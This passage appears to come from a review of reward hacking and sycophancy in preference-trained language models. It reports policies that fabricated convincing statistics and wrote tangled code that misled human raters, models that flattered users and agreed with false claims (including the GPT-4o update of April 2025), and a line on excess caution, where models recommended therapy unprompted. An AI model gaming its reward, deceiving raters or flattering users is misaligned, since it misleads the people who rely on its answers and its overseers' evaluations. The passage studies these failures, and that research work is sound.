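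Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, repeated the experiment with a gold model of 70 billion parameters to find out how much more labels help. They drew 600 responses to each of 1,000 prompts from Arena, which gave up to 300,000 comparisons. The gain in gold score followed this rule closely:

gain is roughly proportional to √(the smaller of KL and ln M)

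Here M is the number of comparisons. We can see why by treating each response's true value as a random draw from a bell curve. M comparisons involve at most 2M responses, so the labels can't help a policy find anything better than the best of 2M draws, and that best value rises very slowly with the number of draws. Squaring the number of labels, say from 10,000 to 100 million, would raise this limit by only about 41%. A developer should therefore let the policy drift further as labels accumulate, but only in proportion to the logarithm of the number of labels.

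That ceiling again applies to the gold model's score. If the labels came from raters who favour flattery, the same rule would describe how slowly a policy gets better at flattering them.

Misfit can also be much cruder than in these smooth curves. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) describes a reward model that had accidentally learned to give high scores to responses containing apologies. The policy apologised persistently, and training collapsed. Raters would presumably have tired of the apologies quickly, and if so, this counts as hacking even under the disposition account.

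### Human ratings under light optimisation

Few studies use human ratings instead of a gold model. Choi, Nam and Lee (2026), in *Predicting Human-Gain Curves under Local Proxy Optimization from Repeated Ratings*, used summaries, translations and stories that several people had already rated. They treated one person's ratings as the proxy and the average of the other people's ratings as the gold standard. In another test, they used GPT-4o's scores as the proxy. They then simulated optimisation by giving more weight to texts with high proxy scores and recalculating the average human rating.

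For small amounts of optimisation, they derive a curve of the same form as the one for best-of-N:

gain in human rating ≈ A × √KL + B × KL

A measures how closely the human ratings follow the proxy, and a negative B means the gains start to level off. Choi and colleagues estimated both numbers from 30% of the texts and predicted the gains on the rest. Their predictions were better than those based only on the consistency of the human ratings, so a proxy's value depended on more than that consistency.

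However, Choi and colleagues checked only a very narrow range, up to a KL of 0.1, and picking the better of two responses already gives 0.19. The study therefore can't show whether human ratings eventually fall as gold scores do. They also trained a policy with direct preference optimisation, and it achieved about half the gain expected from reweighting, but a reward model scored that test.

The quality account and the disposition account both fit these results. Optimising for one person's ratings can please other people either because they all recognise better summaries or because they share a taste for a certain style. If all the raters made the same error, the summaries they wrongly preferred would still count as improvements.

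### Raters approve more wrong answers

Wen and colleagues tested people on the output of fully trained policies, using tasks with known answers. In the reading task, the policy received a passage of about 5,000 tokens (roughly 3,700 words) and a question with two possible answers, and had to choose one and argue for it. In the programming task, it wrote solutions to difficult problems. Both policies were small, with 7 billion parameters each.

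The 35 raters for the reading task were experienced readers, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students. They had three minutes to decide which answer was right and could consult the passage. Ten students with programming experience had ten minutes to decide whether a program was correct, and could run their own tests. Raters earned more for correct judgements, did not know whether a response came from the model before or after training, and never saw the same question twice.

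For the reading task, Wen and colleagues tried two reward models, one fitted to Arena votes and the other to judgements of similar arguments by people with no time limit. The programming reward was the automatic check described earlier, which ran only the two simplest tests. In the table, approval means a rater thought the response was more likely right than wrong.

| Task and training reward | Change in approval (percentage points) | Raters' error rate, before and after training | Wrong responses approved, before and after training |
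|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, Arena votes | +9.4 | 40.8%, 48.2% | 46.7%, 70.2% |
| Reading, untimed judgements | +6.0 | 42.9%, 58.5% | 41.0%, 65.1% |
| Programming, two simplest tests | +14.3 | 31.3%, 45.7% | 29.6%, 47.9% |

The policies' actual correctness barely changed. The last column covers only questions that the policy got wrong both before and after training, so a change in which questions it got wrong cannot explain the rise. In the second row, raters ended up doing worse than chance.

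Carelessness doesn't explain the raters' extra errors. The readers used their full three minutes both before and after the policy was trained, and the programmers spent slightly longer on the trained policy's work (558 seconds against 540). Between 71% and 90% of raters, depending on the setup, made more errors after the training. When Wen and colleagues rewarded the policy for actual correctness instead, it became more accurate and its wrong answers misled people far less often, so the cause was the reward and not the training method.

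The trained reading policy invented more convincing evidence, and one rater cited its made-up statistics as a reason to agree. It also stopped contradicting itself halfway through an argument, which had made wrong answers easy to spot. The trained programming policy wrote tangled code, so raters relied on running their own tests. Its wrong programs could pass all of these tests, even though they hadn't been used in training. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* attributes such behaviour in general to evaluators that can't tell a valid argument from a fabricated one and so give both the same score, which leads training to favour whichever is easier to produce.

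This is strong evidence of rater error, and it fits the considered-judgement account's prediction that hacking will be common where checking takes a long time. Most people would need about 15 minutes to read the passage, and the raters had three. They were wrong more than 40% of the time even before training. But Wen and colleagues did not vary the time limit, so we don't know how much of the effect would remain if raters had an hour.

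The results also can't distinguish considered judgement from quality, because the "correct" answers in the reading task are the ones several people chose when working without a time limit. The programming task is a little closer to measuring quality directly, because it scores programs by whether they pass tests.

The disposition account fits less well. These raters were paid to be right, so when they approved a wrong answer they failed at what they were trying to do. A defender of that account could reply that ordinary preference labels record what people prefer, and that nobody pays Arena's voters for accuracy.

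Giving raters more time may not solve the problem. In the second row, the reward model learned from people with no time limit, and the policy still became more misleading. The reward model may have copied their judgements badly, though, in which case misfit was partly to blame.

### Which features win comparisons?

Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, looked for signs in the labels that raters prefer responses that agree with the user. They had GPT-4 compare 15,000 pairs of responses from the helpfulness part of HH-RLHF on 23 features, such as which response was more truthful, more assertive or closer to the user's views. Using only these features, they predicted the raters' choices correctly 71.3% of the time, about as often as a 52-billion-parameter reward model trained on the same data.

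No single feature changed a response's chance of winning by more than about six percentage points. Matching the user's beliefs, biases and preferences consistently had one of the largest effects, though not always the largest. Truthfulness also helped a response win.

This analysis doesn't show whether raters chose agreement when the user was wrong. GPT-4 could also have misjudged some features, or missed others that explain the choices better. Sharma and colleagues therefore ran a more direct test with 266 common misconceptions. For each, a user stated the misconception, and five crowdworkers without internet access chose between a response that corrected it with an explanation and one that argued persuasively for it. The test was demanding because the persuasive response was the highest-scoring of 4,096 attempts.

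The crowdworkers usually preferred the correction, but less reliably for harder misconceptions. The reward model used to train Claude 2 showed the same weakness, and scored the false response higher for 45% of the hardest misconceptions. When the alternative was a correction without an explanation, it scored the false response higher 95% of the time. The 95% figure overstates the model's bias towards agreement, since a detailed argument may score higher than an unexplained correction for other reasons.

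The crowdworkers had not written the prompts, so the false responses did not flatter them. The effect of difficulty suggests that some of them shared the misconception, because there is no obvious reason why they would care more about being kind to the user when a fact is obscure. This supports the quality and considered-judgement accounts, under which choosing a false response is a mistake.

Optimising against Claude 2's reward model had mixed effects on sycophancy. When Sharma and colleagues used it to select the best of up to 32 responses, the selected responses were less likely to adopt a user's wrong answer or repeat a user's mistake. But during reinforcement learning, the policy repeated users' mistakes more often, and its feedback on arguments depended more on whether the user liked them. Some sycophancy was present before reinforcement learning began, so preference labels can't be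 the only cause.

Sharma and colleagues also added a request for truthful answers, and the assistant's agreement to give them, before each conversation the reward model scored. The same reward model then selected less sycophantic responses, so it must already have represented something about which responses were truthful but given this too little weight by default. The role-standard account explains this naturally, since the request changed what a good assistant should do in that conversation. But the same result would follow if raters simply prefer whatever the user asked for.

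### When does training increase agreement?

Training on preferences sometimes increases sycophancy, as it did for the models fine-tuned on PRISM ratings, and sometimes reduces it. Shapira and colleagues worked out what determines whether it rises or falls.

In one of their examples, a user suggests that muscle turns into fat without exercise. Let A be 1 for a response that agrees and 0 for a response that corrects the user. If a response's weight is e^(score/β), the factor that multiplies its starting probability in the best policy, their theorem is:

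change in agreement rate = covariance of agreement and weight / average weight

In symbols, with r for the reward model's score and E for an average:

E_trained[A] − E_start[A] = Cov_start(A, e^(r/β)) / E_start[e^(r/β)]

The covariance and the average weight are both calculated over the starting model's responses. The covariance is positive if agreeing responses have higher weights on average than correcting ones. Suppose the starting model agrees 40% of the time, agreeing responses score 1, correcting responses score 0, and β is 1. The weights are 2.72 and 1, the covariance is 0.41 and the average weight is 1.69, so agreement rises by 24 percentage points to 64%. If the starting model agreed only 1% of the time, the same scores would raise agreement to 2.7%. Optimisation therefore increases agreement much less in a model that already corrects the user reliably.

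When a strong penalty keeps the policy close to the starting model, the rule simplifies, and agreement increases if agreeing responses have a higher average score than correcting ones. Shapira and colleagues call this a positive mean reward gap. With a weaker penalty, a few corrections with very high scores can make agreement fall even when the gap is positive. Suppose every agreeing response scores 1, while 90% of corrections score 0 and the other 10% score 5. Agreeing responses have the higher average, 1 against 0.5, so agreement increases under a strong penalty (β = 10). Under a weaker one (β = 1), the few high-scoring corrections outweigh the agreeing responses, and agreement falls. Best-of-N selection follows a similar rule, but it depends on a response's rank among the starting model's responses instead of its exact score.

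Shapira and colleagues tested how often real reward models favour agreement, using factual questions in which a user suggests an answer or challenges the model with "Are you sure?". For each prompt they generated 128 responses, instructing the model to support the user in 64 and to put accuracy first in the other 64. Three public reward models, ranging from 0.4 billion to 7 billion parameters, scored all the responses.

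Agreeing responses had the higher average score on roughly 30% to 40% of prompts. The reward models therefore favoured correction on most prompts, but a developer who looked only at the overall average would miss the large minority where training favours agreement. When Shapira and colleagues applied best-of-N selection to a different policy, sycophancy increased with N on the prompts where agreement had scored higher and decreased on the rest, as the theory predicts.

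The 30–40% figure is less certain as a measure of sycophancy. Shapira and colleagues acknowledge that the two sets of instructions may have produced different styles, and they did not control for length or emotional tone. A reward model that gives higher scores to an encouraging tone would seem to favour agreement. Agreement also wasn't clearly wrong on every prompt. In one, the user asks for the model's favourite colour and suggests blue.

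The theory supports Shapira and colleagues' view of sycophancy as a product of people's preferences if labels are unlimited and the Bradley-Terry model describes the raters exactly. Under those assumptions, the reward model favours agreement on average only if the raters do, taking into account the strength of their preferences. This may not hold without the second assumption. In one of the paper's examples, raters' choices favour agreement by an average of 0.32 in log-odds, but the best-fitting scores favour correction by 0.07.

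The experiment doesn't settle the matter, because no raters labelled these responses. A small reward model might score the claim about muscle and fat higher because its raters liked agreement, or because it hasn't learned the fact. The share of affected prompts was similar for all three reward models, which is some evidence that missing knowledge isn't the main cause, but even the largest model was small. Sharma and colleagues examined human choices directly, so their work is better evidence that preferences contribute.

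The theorem applies to any behaviour that someone can mark as present or absent, whether or not the behaviour is bad, so it is neutral between the accounts. On the disposition account, we would need to know whether raters favoured the agreeing responses before calling the result hacking.

Shapira and colleagues also calculate the smallest penalty that stops training from increasing agreement. It is β times the natural logarithm of the ratio of the average weight of agreeing responses to that of correcting responses. In the first example above, the penalty equals 1, which cancels the advantage and leaves the policy agreeing 40% of the time, as it did before training. The penalty therefore doesn't remove existing sycophancy. It also requires a reliable way to detect agreement with a false claim, and Shapira and colleagues do not test it in training.

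### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT on Thursday 24 April 2025 and finished the next day. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. By Sunday, OpenAI had concluded that something was wrong and changed the model's instructions to limit the damage. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week.

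OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the company trains its models on several reward signals, including correctness, safety and whether users like the responses. The update it discusses added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI's early assessment was that this and other changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. Each change had looked beneficial on its own. OpenAI gave no figures for how much each one contributed.

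The usual checks did not stop the release. Automated evaluations looked good, and a small group of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but they were more concerned about its tone and style, and none explicitly reported sycophancy. OpenAI's release process had no test for sycophancy. The company went ahead with the release because users had reacted well, and later called this the wrong decision.

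The update would have passed if the target had been whatever users favour when they try a model. OpenAI's two explanations give different reasons for rejecting it. In the first, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI blames too much attention to short-term feedback and promises to give more weight to long-term satisfaction. That fits the considered-judgement account, or a disposition account tied to what users choose later. In the second, OpenAI points out that its Model Spec, the published description of how its models should behave, explicitly discourages sycophancy. That fits the role-standard account. The update failed by both standards, so the episode can't show which one OpenAI would follow if they conflicted, for example over flattery that users still endorsed after a year.

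A simpler explanation is that the trial measured users' preferences badly. OpenAI monitored user feedback, among other signals, over the weekend before it reversed the update, so people may have liked the new version less once many more of them had used it for longer. A defender of the disposition account could then say that the trial had the right target but a poor sample.

OpenAI made its release process less reliant on such samples. It committed to blocking a release over problems with a model's behaviour, including problems identified through testers' qualitative judgements, even when user trials look good.

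## Whose standard are raters told to apply?

The GPT-4o update violated a standard that OpenAI itself had written. If labels measure how well a response meets the norms of an assistant's role, somebody has to set those norms, and a rater comparing two responses may not know whether to apply the company's norms, the public's or their own.

Suppose a rater picks the response that praises the baker's loss-making plan, but the developer thinks the warning is better. Whether the developer should overrule the rater depends on what the rater's job is. Coyne argues that developers rarely say what that job is.

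### Three roles for a rater

In the extension role, raters stand in for designers who don't have time to judge every response. They should answer as the designers would, so a designer who disagrees with a label has no reason to keep it.

When raters serve as a source of evidence, they tell the designers something the designers didn't know. This may be a fact, such as whether a drug dose is correct, or a community's opinion, such as whether people find a joke offensive. A designer can still reject the label, but it would be irrational to ignore it.

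In the authority role, a label counts because of who the raters are, much as a vote does. It gives the designers a reason to change the model even if they are still convinced the raters are wrong. Coyne accepts that no single rater has this authority. A group can have it if its members represent the public and the company agrees to defer to them, which makes the group a kind of "mini-legislature".

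One objection is that the company hires the raters and writes their questions. Coyne replies that governments also create independent agencies and then don't interfere with them. But a law usually protects an agency, while a company can drop a panel whose answers it dislikes.

Each role calls for a different procedure:

| | Extension | Evidence about facts | Evidence about a community | Authority |
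|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whom to choose | People who judge as the designers would | People with relevant knowledge | A representative sample, or people who know the community well | A random, representative sample |
| What to ask | Which response best fits company policy? | Given what you know, is this true? | Would most people find this offensive? | Should the system be able to produce this? |
| How to check labels | Agreement with the designers or among raters | Agreement among raters | Neither kind of agreement | Neither kind of agreement |
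| How to combine them | Usually the majority's choice | Usually the majority's choice | The share of raters on each side | Whatever is fair, perhaps majority rule |

Agreement among raters is a sensible check when the question has one right answer. But if 60% of a community finds a joke offensive, careful raters should disagree about it. Removing the dissenters or recording only the majority's verdict would distort the measurement.

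Coyne rules out combining extension with authority, because raters cannot both copy the designers and be independent of them. Extension and evidence usually conflict too, except when the designers want raters to find something out for them. Evidence and authority combine more easily. A jury, for example, may deserve obedience both because it tends to be right and because its members were chosen at random.

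### Hiring people who agree with the designers

OpenAI's researchers wrote of InstructGPT that "we are aligning to our preferences", and Coyne treats the project as a case of extension. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* describes a procedure that largely fits this reading. OpenAI compared candidates' labels with its researchers' own on two tasks, flagging sensitive text and ranking responses, and sought roughly 75% agreement on each. The researchers also graded the answers candidates wrote to sensitive prompts, seeking a score of about 6 out of 7. The roughly 40 people they hired could ask about hard cases in a shared chat room. Most comparisons received only one label, which is acceptable if raters stand in for the researchers but would be strange if they were meant to decide the standard collectively.

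However, the paper lists several influences besides the researchers' preferences, including the preferences of the raters and of the customers who wrote the prompts. Many of these customers came from a waiting list that had started with OpenAI employees. The paper also describes its target as the user's intention, which raters had to infer from the prompt. So the researchers largely wanted raters to work out what somebody else wanted. This is the exception that Coyne allows, in which extension and evidence fit together.

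OpenAI alone set the order of priorities. It told raters to put helpfulness first when labelling training data, but to put truthfulness and harmlessness first for most tasks in the final evaluations. In those evaluations, raters could still choose a response that was much more helpful and only slightly less truthful or harmless, unless the subject was high-stakes, such as medical or legal advice. A conscientious rater could therefore prefer one of two responses when labelling training data and the other in the final evaluations, even if their opinion of each response stayed the same.

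For borderline cases, the evaluation instructions told raters to ask which response they would rather receive from a customer assistant helping them with the task. That question invited raters to judge by their own tastes, even though the rest of the instructions told them to apply OpenAI's criteria.

OpenAI also divided its raters into five groups, trained reward models on four groups at a time and tested them on the fifth. The models predicted the fifth group's choices 69.6% of the time, compared with 72.4% for raters whose labels they had learned from, so the labels were not mainly personal quirks. But all the raters had passed the same screening and read the same instructions, so the test can't show whether they shared OpenAI's standard or had similar tastes.

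### Letting raters interpret the words

Anthropic's researchers wanted raters to decide for themselves what "helpful" and "harmful" meant. According to *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, they chose their regular raters mainly for the sophistication and variety of their conversations with the model, and did not screen them for agreement. The researchers hoped to benefit from the "wisdom of the crowd", so Coyne places the project in the evidence role.

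The instructions in the paper's appendix left raters less freedom than this suggests. In one example, a user asks what a flight from Dallas to Atlanta costs, and the model answers $317. The instructions call this "a terrible response" because the model had no way of knowing the price. A good response, according to the instructions, admits this and offers a rough estimate. Raters also had to favour politeness, avoid rewarding needless chatter and expect the model to refuse highly inappropriate requests. The researchers talked to their regular raters on Slack every day, including about difficult cases. A rater who followed all this guidance was applying Anthropic's idea of a good assistant.

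Raters did not always follow the standard they were given. They often preferred responses containing web links that didn't work, although the instructions warned that the model invented links.

The lack of screening for agreement is also weak evidence about the raters' role. When the researchers had raters review each other's conversations, raters who discussed difficult subjects tended to get lower agreement scores because their choices were harder, so the scores were a poor guide to quality. This practical reason for not relying on agreement would apply equally if the raters were meant to copy the researchers.

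### Asking about one rule at a time

Glaese, McAleese and colleagues (2022), in *Improving alignment of dialogue agents via targeted human judgements*, gave raters much narrower questions. They were training Sparrow, a DeepMind chatbot that could search the web, to follow 23 rules, such as not making threats and not offering financial advice. A rater saw one rule, tried to talk the chatbot into breaking it, and then judged whether it had. In a separate task, raters chose the best of several responses.

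To find out whether specific rules helped, the researchers collected 1,078 conversations and had two raters check each one against every rule. Raters agreed more about whether the chatbot had broken any specific rule about harm (Krippendorff's alpha of 0.53) than about whether it had said anything that "could be considered harmful" (0.37). Raters probably disagree about harm partly because they disagree about what the word covers.

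Raters agreed less when asked the vaguer question, but their answers identified harms that no specific rule covered. When the researchers asked people to provoke harm of any kind, at least 19 of 566 conversations revealed such harms.

Coyne assigns Sparrow to the evidence role because whether a response breaks a rule looks like a matter of fact. But DeepMind's researchers wrote the rules, after consulting published research and a legal expert. A ban on financial advice is a decision about what a chatbot should do, and the raters could only report whether the chatbot had complied. Coyne treats designers' choice of principles as extension when a language model applies them, and the same reasoning should hold when people do. Glaese and colleagues warn that their method could enforce harmful rules as easily as good ones, and want users and affected groups to help write future rules.

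### Choosing whose labels count

*Jury Learning* (Gordon, Patel and colleagues, 2022) proposes a method that lets the builder of a system decide whose labels count. The researchers built a classifier that detects toxic comments, not a chatbot. Their data came from 17,280 people, with five rating each comment. Two people rating the same comment disagreed 36% of the time about whether it was toxic.

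The software learns to predict how each of these people would rate a new comment. The builder then describes a jury, for example six women and six men. The software repeatedly draws juries that fit the description, averages the predicted ratings within each, and takes the median of those averages as the verdict.

Gordon and colleagues asked moderators of online communities to design juries and analysed 16 of them. The share of non-White members in the juries was 2.9 times that in the original data. The juries' verdicts differed from those of a standard classifier on 13.6% of comments, which tended to be the more divisive ones. Some of these differences may have come from the new prediction method rather than the choice of jurors.

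Coyne cites this as an example of the authority role because the outcome depends on who the raters are. Yet the jurors barely meet Coyne's conditions. They need not represent the public, and they never see the comment, because a model predicts their votes. The builder holds the power and, as Gordon and colleagues acknowledge, could deliberately exclude a relevant group. They recommend publishing each jury's make-up so that people can challenge it.

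The moderators also had different reasons for giving some groups more say. Seven mentioned a group's experience or knowledge of the subject, which is a reason to treat its members' judgments as evidence. Six mentioned that a group had been marginalised or harmed, which is closer to a claim that the group should have authority.

### Public input in 2025 and 2026

OpenAI now publishes much of its standard in the Model Spec. RTInsights' *OpenAI's New Guidelines for Reinforcement Learning and Fine-tuning* reported that the company intended researchers and raters to use the document as guidelines when creating RLHF data. Raters who do so are in the extension role, even if the guidelines are reasonable. The document also settles many conflicts in advance by ranking OpenAI's instructions first, then those of the developer who built the application, then the user's.

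In *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), OpenAI says it hopes more people can "help shape" AI. It had tried one way of doing this in August 2025, when it asked members of the public to rank four responses to each prompt by their own preference. A reasoning model ranked the same responses according to the Model Spec, and OpenAI looked at where the two rankings differed. The public's rankings served as evidence of their preferences, but OpenAI decided whether to change the Spec. It said it would be less likely to change rules higher in the Spec's hierarchy, especially its own platform-level ones.

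In a follow-up, OpenAI showed participants six criteria that a response might meet and asked them to rate each from −10 (avoid this) to 10 (do this). Unlike a ranking, these ratings record how much people care about each criterion. Participants could also add their own criteria, but nobody else rated those, so the ratings can't show how widely others shared them.

*Collective Constitutional AI* (2024) came closer to giving the public the authority role by fine-tuning a model on principles drawn from public input. The model showed less bias on nine social dimensions than one trained on a developer's principles, and performed equally well at language and mathematics. These results are a good reason to consult the public, but they don't show that the public had authority. With authority, the public's principles would have counted even if they had produced a worse model.

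### Self-defeat, fragmentation and misattribution

Coyne describes three ways a confused role can damage a project. One is self-defeat, in which parts of a procedure work against each other, as in InstructGPT's hiring test. OpenAI wanted raters who could recognise text that would upset different groups, and asked candidates which groups they felt able to judge for. But it also scored candidates on how often they agreed with its researchers about which text was sensitive. A candidate from Bangladesh who flagged an insult the researchers had missed would lose marks for showing the knowledge OpenAI was looking for. The damage was probably limited, because the cut-off was flexible and agreement was only one of the criteria.

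In fragmentation, raters fill a gap in the instructions differently. Coyne's example is InstructGPT, whose raters were told to ensure that responses were helpful, truthful and harmless. Faced with the baker's plan, one rater might consider what OpenAI would want, another what they know about running a business, and a third what the public would expect. Coyne suggests that such confusion partly explains low agreement between raters. The Sparrow experiment is consistent with this, but it varied how specific the rules were, not whose standard raters should apply.

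All 19 InstructGPT raters who answered a survey agreed that the instructions made clear what they were supposed to do. But they could all have agreed even if they interpreted "helpful" differently.

Misattribution means describing the raters' role in a way the procedure doesn't support. It can shift blame, because a company may seem to have deferred to its raters when it had steered them. Coyne gives no separate example of misattribution but says that many cases of self-defeat also qualify. Coyne cites Anthropic's Slack discussions as a minor case of self-defeat.

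At one stage, Anthropic's models recommended therapy whenever users expressed any displeasure. The researchers traced this problem largely to their own design of the harm task. Raters had to choose the more harmful response, so their labels gave little guidance on how to answer a sensitive message well. Someone who had read only that raters defined "harmful" for themselves might blame the raters instead. That misattribution is mild, because Anthropic explained all this in the same paper and published its instructions.

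### A separate pipeline for each kind of judgement

Coyne's remedy is to assign different judgments to different groups. People with relevant knowledge would judge factual accuracy, and a sample of the community would judge offensiveness. The company could decide on style, since it has a legitimate interest in how its product's responses sound. A representative panel would decide how the model should handle political controversies.

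In the baker's case, an accountant could check whether a response catches the $4 loss, while the company decides how warm the tone should be. Separate labels would show whether raters preferred the flattering response for its substance or its tone. This would take more labelling, because a rater can keep only a few rules in mind. Glaese and colleagues asked their raters to check at most five rules per conversation.

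Some qualities can't be judged separately, however. A cheerful tone suits good news but can make a warning easy to miss. If raters scored tone without considering the facts, they would reward cheerfulness in both cases. The developer could add a question about tone in responses that report a loss, but would need different questions for many other situations.

The results must also be weighed against each other. Training on preferences alone made DeepMind's chatbot more popular and more likely to break its rules. Many of the raters who chose the best response had never worked on the rules, so they may have unknowingly rewarded violations. When Sparrow chose among eight candidate responses, it combined the two kinds of judgement like this:

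combined score = P × (R₁ × R₂ × … × Rₙ)^(1/n)

P is the estimated probability that raters would prefer the response to an average one, and each R is the estimated probability that it follows one of the n rules. Suppose a response has a P of 0.73, is 90% likely to break one rule, and certainly follows the other 22. Its score is 0.73 × 0.1^(1/23), or about 0.66. An average response that breaks no rules scores only 0.50, so the chatbot would choose the response that probably breaks a rule. If that rule were the only one, the first response would score 0.07, and the chatbot would choose the average one. Under this formula, adding rules that responses never break makes every other rule count for less. Even so, Sparrow broke its rules in only 8% of adversarial conversations, so the weighting worked tolerably well in practice.

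During reinforcement learning, the researchers used a different method. They put the preference and rule scores on a common scale by subtracting each one's running average and dividing by its running standard deviation, then added them. With this method, the relative weight of the two scores changes as the policy improves. Suppose there is a single rule, scored 1 if the policy follows it and 0 if not. When the policy breaks the rule half the time, the standard deviation is 0.5 and a violation lowers the combined score by 2. When it breaks the rule 2% of the time, the standard deviation is 0.14 and a violation lowers the combined score by about 7. The penalty has more than tripled relative to a fixed gain in preference score, without anyone choosing to increase it.

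Anthropic's researchers reduced excess caution by training on a larger share of helpfulness prompts.

Coyne acknowledges the weighing problem but notes that it affects every method, since a single overall label already contains hidden weights. This is right, and separate scores let a developer change the weights later without collecting new labels. Coyne adds that designers, experts or a representative panel could set the weights, depending on which role suits the question. But somebody must first choose among them, and in all these projects the developer did.

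Coyne gives the example of a model asked who won the 2020 US presidential election. Coyne would let a representative panel choose whether the model answers or declines, even though the question has a correct answer. If the panel chose silence while the raters responsible for accuracy favoured the correct answer, the developer would have to decide which pipeline takes priority. If the developer were free to side with the accuracy raters, the panel's decision would only be advice.

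## Which changes to the task bring labels closer to the target?

After choosing a standard, a developer still has to design a task in which raters apply it. Researchers have tried changing the questions, scales and instructions, and some have replaced raters with language models that apply written criteria. Most of these studies report whether the resulting reward model or policy scores higher on a benchmark. A higher score doesn't show that the labels now measure what the developer intended, because the people who decided which benchmark answers count as right may share the raters' biases.

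### Separate ratings, a forced choice and written reasons

If raters had to score correctness separately, a developer could see whether they chose the flattering reply to the baker despite its omissions. In *HelpSteer2-Preference*, Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2025) tested separate scores and two other changes on the HelpSteer2 data. Three to five raters scored each response for helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. They then chose the better response on a scale from −3 to 3 with no midpoint, and explained the choice in writing. They could refuse to choose only if both responses were useless.

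The target was a written standard, as in the role-standard account. The guidelines put instruction-following first, then correctness, formatting and clarity. Raters were instructed to search the internet when unsure of a fact, to prefer a response that challenged a false premise, and to treat misleading or incomplete answers as less correct. A rater who followed the guidelines should have marked down praise that left out the baker's $4 loss.

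Raters agreed moderately on the preferences, with a weighted kappa of 0.49. Wang and colleagues then kept the three most similar answers to each task, dropped tasks where even those were more than two points apart, and dropped tasks where the average rounded to zero. Agreement rose to 0.88, which they took as a sign of good reliability. But these steps would produce high agreement even from random answers, so the original 0.49 is the better guide to reliability. If three raters answered every task at random, a quarter of the tasks would survive, and kappa on those would be about 0.86, because the survivors are the tasks where all three picked the same side. With five raters, the two-point limit would never remove a task, because at least three of them must pick the same side, and answers on one side are never more than two points apart.

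The researchers trained reward models from Llama 3.1 70B on different parts of the data, then tested them on RewardBench, a set of 2,985 tasks in which the model has to identify the better of two responses.

| What the reward model learned from | RewardBench score |
|---|---|
| Helpfulness ratings only | 93.0 |
| Ratings of all five attributes | 92.4 |
| Preferences, ignoring their strength | 91.5 |
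| Preferences, weighted by their strength | 92.7 |
| Helpfulness ratings, then weighted preferences | 93.7 |
| Written reasons, ending in a choice | 88.1 |
| The choice alone, in the same format | 90.0 |

Weighting by strength multiplies the Bradley-Terry loss by 1, 2 or 3, so a pair labelled "much better" counts three times as much as one labelled "slightly better". With a further adjustment, the best model reached 94.1, the highest score on the public leaderboard in October 2024.

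Rating attributes separately did not raise the RewardBench score, even though the five-attribute model had an advantage because the researchers chose how to combine its outputs by trying combinations on RewardBench itself. The separate ratings may still be useful because they let a developer find responses that raters thought helpful but incorrect, and change the weight on correctness without collecting new labels. RewardBench does not measure these benefits because it tests only the overall choice.

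Training on raters' written explanations lowered the score. Wang and colleagues suspect that a model learns more from the choice alone than from the explanation, though they had only about 6,600 tasks and gave raters little guidance on how to write explanations.

The reasons might still help a developer check what raters were judging. An AI classified 61% of the reasons as discussing correctness, 6% as discussing stylistic qualities such as friendliness, and 1.4% as discussing agreement with the user. Wang and colleagues conclude that the guidelines kept raters focused on substance. This is weak evidence, because raters had just read which considerations were supposed to matter. Wu's participants also gave plausible reasons for choices they had never made.

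RewardBench scores also depend on who decided the right answers. On the hardest chat questions, the best HelpSteer2 model scored 85.7 and another model scored 91.4. The two were within about 2 points on questions where people had chosen the better response, but the other model led by 11 to 19 points where GPT-4 had made the choice. That model's training data apparently included GPT-4's judgements, so part of its lead may come only from having learned GPT-4's preferences.

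Wang and colleagues used their reward model to train a policy. The policy's score on Arena Hard, a test of difficult user requests, rose from 55.7 to 85.0, and its answers on another test became 27% longer. It also improved on a test that corrects for length, so longer answers probably don't explain the whole gain. But AI judges scored all of these tests, and they may give higher scores for some of the same features as the reward model does.

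### Ratings or comparisons?

The HelpSteer2 preferences closely followed the differences in helpfulness ratings, with a correlation of 0.90, but raters gave both in the same task, so they could easily keep them consistent. Comparisons did add detail, because when two responses had the same rating, raters still favoured one 45.5% of the time.

In *Peering Through Preferences*, Bansal, Dang and Grover (2023) collected ratings and comparisons independently. People rated single responses from 1 to 7, and in the comparisons they chose the better of two responses or called them equal. The two methods gave the same result for only 40.6% of 500 pairs. When GPT-3.5 did both tasks, the figure was 42%.

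The methods are more compatible than these figures suggest. They produced opposite winners for only 14.2% of the human pairs. For another 45%, one method produced a tie and the other a winner, which is unsurprising because many responses get the same score on a seven-point scale.

Some of the mismatch may also come from ordinary disagreement between people. Bansal and colleagues found that one person's comparison matched the majority of three others 62.7% of the time, counting it as half a match when only one side called a tie. When we score ratings against comparisons the same way, they match 63.1% of the time. Changing the method therefore seems to have caused little more disagreement than changing the rater, though the two calculations use different samples.

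The choice between ratings and comparisons had a clearer effect on evaluation. Bansal and colleagues trained one reward model on GPT-3.5's ratings and another on its comparisons, and used each to pick the best of 64 responses. When people compared the selected responses with those of an older OpenAI model, the reward model trained on comparisons raised the win rate by 11.2 percentage points and the one trained on ratings raised it by 5.3. When people gave ratings instead, the gains were about 4 points for the model trained on comparisons and 5 for the one trained on ratings. Training on comparisons no longer had an advantage, though the lead for ratings is too small to mean much.

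A researcher who collects ratings assumes that raters have a standard they can apply to one response at a time, and that they use the scale in similar ways. Collecting comparisons requires assuming only that raters can tell which response is better. To find out which labels are closer to the target, the researcher needs to know the right answer independently of both methods.

### Training raters and rewording the question

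The delivery-game experiments in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* met this condition because the researchers taught participants the value of every outcome in the game. The researchers wanted participants to judge clips by either partial return (the total reward during the clip) or regret (how far the decisions fell short of the best available). They could then check whether the labels had moved towards the intended measure, and whether a reward function learned from those labels led to good play.

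| Change to the task | Intended reading | Labels moved towards it? | Learned reward worked better? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Show the partial return or regret of each clip | Partial return | Yes | Yes |
| | Regret | Yes | Yes |
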